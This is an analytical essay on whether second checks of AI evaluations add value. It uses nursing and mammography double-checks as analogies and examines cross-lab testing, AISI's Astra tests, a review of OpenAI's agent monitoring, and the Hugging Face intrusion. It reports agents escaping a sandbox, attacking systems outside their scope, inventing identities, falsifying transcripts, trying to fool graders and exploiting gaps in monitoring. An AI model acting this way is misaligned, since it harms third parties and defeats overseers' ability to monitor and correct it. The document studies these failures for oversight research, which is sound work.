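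*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows that a second check can fail even when it covers the right step. Twenty-nine errors had occurred by the time of the double-check and could still have been stopped, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step together and missed the error.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of earlier research, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the obstacles to double-checking. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check does not prove that anyone checked independently.

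These results are milder than Sagan feared. They mostly describe a procedure that takes up nurses' time and achieves little, without making patients less safe. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, objected even to that reading. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP replied that Koyama and colleagues' review mainly revealed a shortage of good studies, and urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. The checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed were rarely independent, so their study is much better evidence against primed checks than against independent ones.

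### The second reader of a mammogram

Results from breast screening are more favourable to adding checkers. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammogram, and each records whether she should return for further tests. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) evaluated this practice using a year of records from 33 centres in the CO-OPS trial, covering 805,206 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers that screening found, or about 9%.

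The first readers alone would have recalled about 48 women in every 1,000. Recalling every woman either reader flagged would have raised this to 62. The centres instead sent disagreements to arbitration, in which one or more further readers decide, and recalled 41. They also found more cancers than the first readers had. This fits the earlier arithmetic on reviewing only the disagreements.

The extra cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive. Some might never have harmed the women who had them, and the evaluation did not measure whether finding them saved lives. Arbitrators can also dismiss a real cancer.

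Mammogram readers succeed where primed nurses fail partly because each reader judges the original images. A nurse who has just heard the answer mostly confirms it, and can repeat the first nurse's mistake without looking for errors. Each English reader's decision is also recorded separately, so a screening centre can see who missed a cancer that a colleague found. In Cheng's terms, this makes it possible to hold each checker responsible for their own misses. When the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, so one reader's warning doesn't automatically cause a recall but isn't ignored either.

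The tasks also differ in difficulty. Competent readers often disagree about mammograms, so a second reader has more to find than someone double-checking a routine drug dose. Neither set of studies varied blindness, responsibility and arbitration separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Outside tests as reassurance

An outside evaluator that sees a developer's conclusions before forming its own is in much the same position as the primed nurse. It can reduce the risk by recording its findings before it sees the developer's. Comparing the two sets of results afterwards is useful because a difference may expose a mistake by either side.

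Sagan's overcompensation could arise when a developer presents outside tests as covering more than they do. External testers confirmed OpenAI's fix for one weakness in GPT-5.5, but a reader could easily take this as approval of all the model's safeguards. METR earlier had to correct a similar misreading of its work on GPT-4.

Shirking between institutions is harder to see from outside, because evaluators seldom publish which tests they left to others. AISI's early preference for avoiding duplication is sensible if somebody has confirmed that the other effort exists and is good enough. Otherwise, two evaluators can each leave a risk to the other. A system card's list of testers is a poor basis for deciding what to leave to others. For example, another evaluator who saw only UK AISI's name among GPT-6 Astra's testers might have assumed that AISI had finished its work on monitoring, when it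 had not.

Naming an owner for each risk would make such gaps easier to spot, provided the owner also reports what it did not test. Others could still check the same risk. The two mammogram readers examine the same images, and each is responsible for a complete reading.

### Does outside evaluation legitimise releases?

Some critics think that outside evaluators do harm simply by taking part. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that when test results don't affect a model's release, everyone learns to ignore test results. His example is OpenAI's o1, which the company released in 2024 even though evaluators had reported worrying abilities. If o1 caused no serious harm, opponents of regulation could cite it whenever evaluators raised another alarm. Leicht adds that developers can benefit from alarming results, since evidence that a model can scheme or hack is also advertising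 for its capabilities.

Campaigners for strict legal limits on AI go further and argue that outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because developers carry on until someone shows that a model is dangerous, instead of having to show that it is safe. In their view, evaluators who rely on developers for access also have a reason to keep criticism quiet, and their silence looks like approval. They also argue that the money and talent that go into testing could have gone into campaigning for binding rules.

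Defenders of evaluation reply that binding rules need people who can measure the danger. Lawmakers can require existing tests more easily than they can order new ones to be invented, and some defenders credit evaluators with helping to pass the EU AI Act and the state laws in California and New York. Refusing to test might not stop a release and could leave the public with only the developer's word, as with GPT-5.5.

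The defenders' case depends on tests eventually having consequences. If they never do, every alarming report that changes nothing strengthens Leicht's warning. He does not want evaluators to stop. He suggests that their results should lead to clear recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", which could come from a separate body that weighs all the results. He also wants each report to make clear whether it describes a danger in the current model or a trend that may become dangerous later.

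A recommendation to release without limits, at the favourable end of that scale, comes close to the safety certificate that AISI declined to issue. Evaluators could avoid this by recommending only delays and restrictions, and by stating in each report that the absence of a recommendation is not approval. A developer could still quote the favourable parts, but if the evaluator is free to publish the full report, anyone could check the quotation against it.

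## What have repeated evaluations of the same models found?

Since 2025, outside evaluators have published results on several models and safeguards that the developers had already tested. Some results confirmed the developer's findings, and others revealed something new. But outside evaluators and developers often reached different answers because their tests differed in ways that the headline numbers didn't show.

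### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's released models, then published the results in August. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for the disagreements still apply. The companies were not on especially good terms. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August for allegedly breaching its terms of service.

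OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both teams used the public developer interface (API), and each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with Anthropic's tools.

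OpenAI tested how often the models hallucinated, or stated false things as fact, by asking them factual questions without web search. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements, but they were often wrong when they did answer. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, and also more false ones. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to answer. The Claude models would therefore rank above o3 on hallucination rate alone but below it on the number of correct answers.

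Anthropic measured a different kind of refusal and got what looks like the reverse result. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 refused inappropriately more often than any other model, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Their conversations placed the models in extreme simulated situations, and they counted refusals of low-risk requests. OpenAI had measured caution about uncertain facts, while Anthropic had measured caution about danger, and a model can easily have more of one than the other.

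The jailbreak results show how much scores can depend on the grader. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and used an automated grader to score the answers. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord who despised certain tenants asked how to turn them away without sounding unprofessional. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and recommended applying them equally to everyone, but the grader marked its answer as a failure. The grader passed Sonnet 4's answer, which gave similar advice but opened with a blunt refusal.

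Some of the difference was real, because the Claude models were more vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past.

Anthropic's scores also came from an AI grader, Claude Opus 4, which usually did not know which model it was judging. Kim and colleagues found that some graders favour models from their own company, and hiding the names may not prevent this. Any such bias would have helped the Claude models, which makes it more convincing that o3 matched or beat them on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks.

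OpenAI wrote that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It found Anthropic's less conventional scenarios valuable, such as those that tested whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's tests had taught Anthropic about limitations in its own models. They also argued that no single team can explore every useful way of designing such scenarios, which is a good reason for several teams to evaluate the same models.

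Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Each knew its own models better than the other's, and the tests deliberately created difficult situations that ordinary users would rarely meet. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so they might miss weaknesses in another company's models. For example, it had built most of its 13 scheming scenarios, which tested whether a model would lie or break rules under pressure, around its own smaller reasoning models. It ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

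The labs also tested Claude with different settings. OpenAI mostly had its step-by-step reasoning switched on, while Anthropic had it switched off. This could affect the results considerably, and not always in the expected direction. In a test where a maths tutor had to avoid giving away the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with it.

The companies called the exercise a pilot, and they do not appear to have published a second round. OpenAI thought that common tools and standards would make another round easier, and that government institutes were well placed to help with this.

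### Joint tests by government institutes

The institutes have been working on those standards through an international network with ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan and Kenya. In July 2025, the network reported a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. AISI describes the purpose as improving the methods for testing agents, so the exercise was not mainly an attempt to verify a developer's claims. Adan and colleagues looked at who designed the joint tests and who ran them, and found that not all members did the same work.

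The network has since written guidance on what evaluators need to match before they compare results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) highlights the settings used to run the model and the criteria used to score its answers. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds language and culture, because a safeguard may work differently depending on where people use the system.

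The limit on how much computation an agent can use is one of the easiest settings to overlook. An agent that can work for longer or write more text has more chances to recover from a mistake. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, which tasks they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Two institutes with different limits could therefore publish different results for the same model even if neither made an error.

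The language of a test can make its result misleading. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI found that the Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests translated into Guaraní, a South American language, apparently because they did not understand them. A scorer would count this as a success for the safeguards, but the resistance might disappear once a later model learned the language better.

Scoring can also go wrong when a model reaches the right answer by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An evaluator who checks only whether the model completed the task would record some of that cheating as skill, while one who reads the transcripts might not.

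The British and American institutes have also tested models jointly, so a report from both is not necessarily two independent checks. In 2024, they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

### Two scores for Astra on the same day

A single evaluator can get very different scores for the same model by changing the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 3, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

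A harness is the software that presents the task to a model, passes on the model's moves, and controls how much of the earlier work remains available to it. The foundation got the lower score with the standard harness it uses for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what remains available to the model. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores.

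A buyer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features may care more about the higher score, but someone ranking models from different companies needs the lower one. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be misleading, because the rival might also score higher with software built for it.

If one laboratory had published only the 62.7% score and another only the 99.9% score, readers would reasonably have suspected a mistake. They might have paid for a third test, which would probably have produced a score close to one of the first two, depending on the harness. Asking both laboratories which harness they had used would have been cheaper.

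### What counts as a hardened target?

Evaluators have also seemed to disagree about whether Astra can break into well-protected computer systems. OpenAI put Astra in Critical, its highest risk category for hacking. The category is for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

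Irregular tested Astra separately, and its results were somewhat less alarming. It found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had not succeeded against "fully hardened" ones.

UK AISI then built a harder test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December. The institute simulated the network of a fictional research company, with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. It told the models to gain control of the research systems but not how to do it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, never succeeded.

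For Sol, this confirmed by a different method what OpenAI had reported, that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. For Astra, AISI's result supports OpenAI's rating more than Irregular's caution. But AISI's network lacked some defences that a careful company would have. No security staff or AI system responded to the attack, one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI and Irregular could both be right if they meant different things by "hardened".

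AISI's test was also flawed, because a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords. If Sol had the same extra access, the mistake doesn't explain why Astra did so much better. But it makes it harder to judge how either model would have done from outside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. A developer who repeats outside evaluators' tests can sometimes catch their errors.

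Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped each run after 24 hours would have recorded more than half of Astra's successes as failures and might have concluded that the network was safe.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

UK AISI's findings are less consistent with OpenAI's account of Astra on whether a model will attack a network it should leave alone, which is a separate question from whether it is able to attack one.

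OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work, such as making unauthorised payments or getting around controls.

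UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulated hacking exercises, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on September 28. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted area in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive simulated software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

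These findings do not directly contradict OpenAI's, because the two organisations tested Astra on different work. A model can behave better than its predecessor on average but much worse in one dangerous kind of work. Suppose that hacking makes up 1% of tasks, and that serious misconduct rises from 6.3% to 29.2% on those tasks but falls from 1% to 0.24% on all others. Overall misconduct then falls by half, from 1.05% to 0.53%. The 6.3% and 29.2% are AISI's figures, and the other numbers are invented.

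Part of the increase may also reflect skill, because a supply-chain attack is difficult to complete and a weaker model might try and fail. An evaluator measuring willingness should therefore count attempts as well as completed attacks. AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

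Astra's requests for permission complicate the scoring further. It often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. One scorer might give Astra credit for asking, while another might think it worse to ask and then go ahead without a real answer. AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems, so unclear instructions can explain only some of the attacks.

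AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation, which could have made it more reckless or more careful than in real use. AISI concluded that similar behaviour is possible in the real world. It had some reason to worry, since it had earlier disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had reached the live internet and targeted real people and organisations. Most of those actions came from an Anthropic model, and two came from Sol.

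The halved number of flags in OpenAI's own tests can also be interpreted in more than one way. Three months before Astra's release, METR (2026) assessed Sol, partly using internal incidents that OpenAI had shared. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra, but the possibility makes a fall in flags weaker evidence of improvement when the model has a lot of information about how people monitor it.

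*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted supply chain attacks, but the launch announcement leaves them out. Someone who read only the announcement would have got a much more favourable impression of the model.

OpenAI had itself reported that, of the older models, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, and AISI found the same order. OpenAI's internal tests also caught a similar problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it scrapped partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI can evidently detect this sort of behaviour, and I think AISI's contribution was to show how common it could become in one kind of task where OpenAI's summary had suggested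 improvement.

### Faults in the safeguards

Outsiders have made some of their clearest discoveries by attacking products and safeguards. A working attack is easier to interpret than a score, because the developer can usually reproduce it.

An early example involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI had tested the agent's security and gave CAISI, the American institute, early access so that its experts could learn how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws CAISI found that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked them. After more work, it combined the flaws with an attack on the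 AI itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. The team had experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and either group alone might have missed the combination.

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit AI safety group, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents its staff use. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and question some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that could not leave the building.

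METR found several weaknesses that could, in principle, have let an agent hide some of its actions from the monitors or exceed its permissions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the activity by agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The rest could have gone unexamined even if the monitors had worked perfectly.

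OpenAI said that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. The public therefore has independent evidence of the vulnerabilities but only OpenAI's statement that they were fixed. Testing the fixes would overlap almost completely with the original review, but it could still change what outsiders conclude. OpenAI's later claim that it monitors all of Astra's work needs a similar check, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

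OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. METR assessed the internal models of four developers earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The monitoring review gives readers no such assurance. Both groups expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

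### Confirmations, new findings and measurement disputes

The table sorts the main cases by what the additional test contributed. A measurement dispute is a difference in results that comes at least partly from the set-up, the scoring or the meaning of a term. The 2025 joint exercise is not in the table because its purpose was to improve test methods.

| Case | Earlier result | What the further check added | Type |
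|---|---|---|---|
| o3's conduct in simulated dangerous situations, 2025 | OpenAI had found its reasoning models robust | Anthropic reached a similar view with its own scenarios | Confirmation |
| Refusals by o3 and Claude, 2025 | OpenAI found that Claude refused far more factual questions | Anthropic found that o3 refused more harmless requests | Measurement dispute |
| Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, 2025 | OpenAI's automated grader put Claude slightly behind | OpenAI's staff traced most of the gap to grading errors | Measurement dispute |
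| ChatGPT Agent's security, 2025 | OpenAI had tested the product internally | CAISI found two flaws and a way to exploit them | New finding |
| Sol's attacks on hardened targets | OpenAI said Sol could not complete them alone | UK AISI saw Sol fail every time | Confirmation |
| Astra's attacks on hardened targets | OpenAI rated Astra Critical; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | UK AISI saw Astra succeed in every completed run, with some defences missing | Measurement dispute |
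| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the standard harness | 99.9% with OpenAI's features | Measurement dispute |
| Astra's unrequested attacks | OpenAI said Astra stayed within scope better than Sol | UK AISI found more attacks outside the permitted area | New finding, with some dispute over measurement |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | OpenAI ran the system and was expanding it | METR and Redwood found weaknesses and gaps in coverage | New finding; fixes unverified |

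The proportions in this table are a poor guide to how often a second check finds something, because published cases over-represent new findings. Newspapers are more likely to report a hidden flaw than a test that agreed with the developer, and evaluators have more reason to write a full report about the flaw. Confirmations often get only a sentence in a system card, if they appear at all. Confidentiality has the opposite effect, because developers with the right to remove sensitive material can keep some discoveries from the public, but it is unlikely to cancel the bias exactly. English screening centres recorded every mammogram reading, including those on which both readers agreed that nothing was wrong, so researchers could measure what the second reader added, but no comparable record exists for AI evaluations.

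## What did separate investigations of the same incident add?

Unlike a test, an incident cannot be rerun, so a second investigator has to work from the records that survive, often ones the first investigator selected. Separate investigators can still check one another's findings if they have different evidence or ask different questions.

Three detailed accounts describe the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents running on the two models escaped their isolated test environment, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

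### Three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July. Schneier quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its incident report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published their report the same day, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

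| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates covered | July 9 to 13 | April 20 to late July | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the evidence from July 7 onwards |
| Evidence held | Its own platform logs, and the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over | Internal logs, security alerts, training records and the models' private reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with private reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
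| Questions asked | What did the intruder do, and what did it reach? | How did the attack happen, why did the safeguards fail, and what should change? | Seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Findings unique to the account | About 17,600 actions reconstructed from the victim's side; five datasets were the only customer content accessed | Missed warnings, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and training that had rewarded similar behaviour | How about 1,200 agents organised themselves, why they attacked, and how many transcripts they had altered |

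Hugging Face and OpenAI recorded the attack from opposite ends, and their records agree on when activity peaked. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face traced 7,677 of the intruder's actions to July 11, far more than to any other day. METR and Redwood found that traffic on the message board, which was inside OpenAI's network, also peaked that day. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because a gap in Hugging Face's logs would not have caused a matching gap in OpenAI's.

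Evidence from only one side of the incident could also be misleading. Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as "the agent". METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' messages to one another, counted about 700 agents taking part in the attack.

### How the companies found the culprit

The clearest benefit of having two investigations came before any of the three reports existed. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in and said the company did not know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

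On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI's staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel those passwords and keys. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail of the incident.

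By comparing evidence, the two companies confirmed OpenAI's involvement within a day, which let OpenAI shut down the tests that were still running. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone. Each company had been investigating what looked like a separate incident, so a planner could not have assigned the investigation to just one of them in advance.

Other companies have confirmed smaller parts of the story. JFrog, which makes the software through which the agents reached the internet, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws the agents had exploited. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. OpenAI (2026) also announced that CrowdStrike, a security company, had been helping to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks. CrowdStrike could catch mistakes, but it was assisting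 OpenAI's lawyers and so was not organisationally independent of OpenAI.

### Disagreement over the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions to their test. This was reasonable, because the five datasets they reached appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do.

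After reading the agents' private reasoning, METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the grader to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way.

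The agents feared that a grader would check how they obtained their answers, but OpenAI was not checking this. They could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents' motive affects what a developer should fix. Keeping solutions off the internet might have prevented the attack if the agents were looking for solutions, but probably not if they were trying to understand the grader, because they already had the answers. METR and Redwood had better evidence of the motive because they had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. Still, a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts, and hundreds of agents may not all have had the same aim.

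OpenAI had the same kind of evidence as METR and Redwood, and wrote that their assessment had informed its own analysis. Yet its report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions and does not mention the other explanation.

### Two reports that did not check each other

The two August reports differ on several points, including the motive. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreed task did not include checking its claims. OpenAI drew on their work but did not set out to verify it.

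The reports differ most seriously on whether the agents managed to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had made the record differ from what happened, though all of these were small and obvious experiments. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave to METR, or if OpenAI was describing its training runs and not the July test. Neither report settles this, although it affects how far anyone can trust the evidence.

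The reports also differ on smaller facts. OpenAI reported that an agent found 14 Hugging Face access credentials at 9:41 a.m. on July 10, while METR and Redwood reported that an agent found two working ones at about 9:40. These are almost certainly the same event, and a short conversation between the investigators could probably have explained the difference.

Comparing the reports also raises the possibility that some of OpenAI's earlier test scores counted cheating as skill. METR and Redwood cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators' lower figure holds for the tasks as a whole, about 270 have no legitimate solution, and models must have produced "correct" answers to at least 70 of those. The estimate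 may be too high, but OpenAI was not checking how agents got their answers.

The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been fully independent. Both reports conclude that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders and showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts for both investigations and had METR and Redwood's findings while it was finishing its own report. The reports' timelines also match closely, partly because METR and Redwood took some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and used 20 exact times from OpenAI to test their method of dating the agents' actions.

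Exchanging drafts would have exposed most of these differences before publication. The two sides could have completed their findings before the exchange, to avoid influencing each other, and left time to look into the differences. Nurses double-checking each other's work can be influenced in this way when the second nurse already knows the first one's answer.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI, and Redwood sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. On July 29, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

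METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. They could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

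OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, from July 29 to July 31, and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. In their first private report to OpenAI, the investigators asked how it had chosen these transcripts. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. For a third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. About 180 of these seem to have been in the first set too, so the investigators received roughly 1,300 different transcripts in all.

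The new transcripts enlarged the sample and gave a better basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. A set selected for signs of the break-in can show how the attack worked, but agents that stayed out are likely to be missing from it. A set selected by use of the message board should include them. The final report counted 533 agents already active on the board, nearly twice the number of transcripts in the first set, and found that over 90% of them joined the attack.

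On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was part of an agent's name. They had first taken it to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. That agent had coordinated much of the work before the attack, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the agents' complex organisation only on the last day.

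If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have had a less accurate report and perhaps no way of knowing it. The extra visits happened because the investigators told OpenAI what was missing and OpenAI chose to provide it. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to provide further data on request, the investigators would have depended less on its goodwill.

The investigators could partly guard against a selective set of records by comparing the transcripts with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, since many had small gaps. This check takes little work, and other outside investigators could use it whenever a company gives them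 two sets of records of the same events.

### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Three people could not have read this evidence themselves. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

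The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

METR was also concerned about bias, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look innocent. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying,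 partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

The second reading did not help because both readers were instances of the same model and made much the same mistake. Kim and colleagues had found that AI graders often share errors, especially when they come from the same company. METR saw no specific case of Sol deliberately misleading the investigators but could not rule it out.

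Hugging Face first tried to analyze the evidence with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Safety filters also blocked METR and Redwood's requests to Sol until OpenAI turned the filters off for them. The two investigations therefore relied on AI models from different developers, which made it less likely that one model's quirks would distort both.

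METR and Redwood could get some of this benefit in a future investigation by having a model like GLM-5.2 read a sample of the same transcripts. The developer could run the model on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send confidential records elsewhere. Agreement between the two models would still not prove much, but the human investigators could use disagreements to decide which transcripts to read in their limited time.

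### OpenAI's power to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It withheld some figures and some details of the research model's training. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

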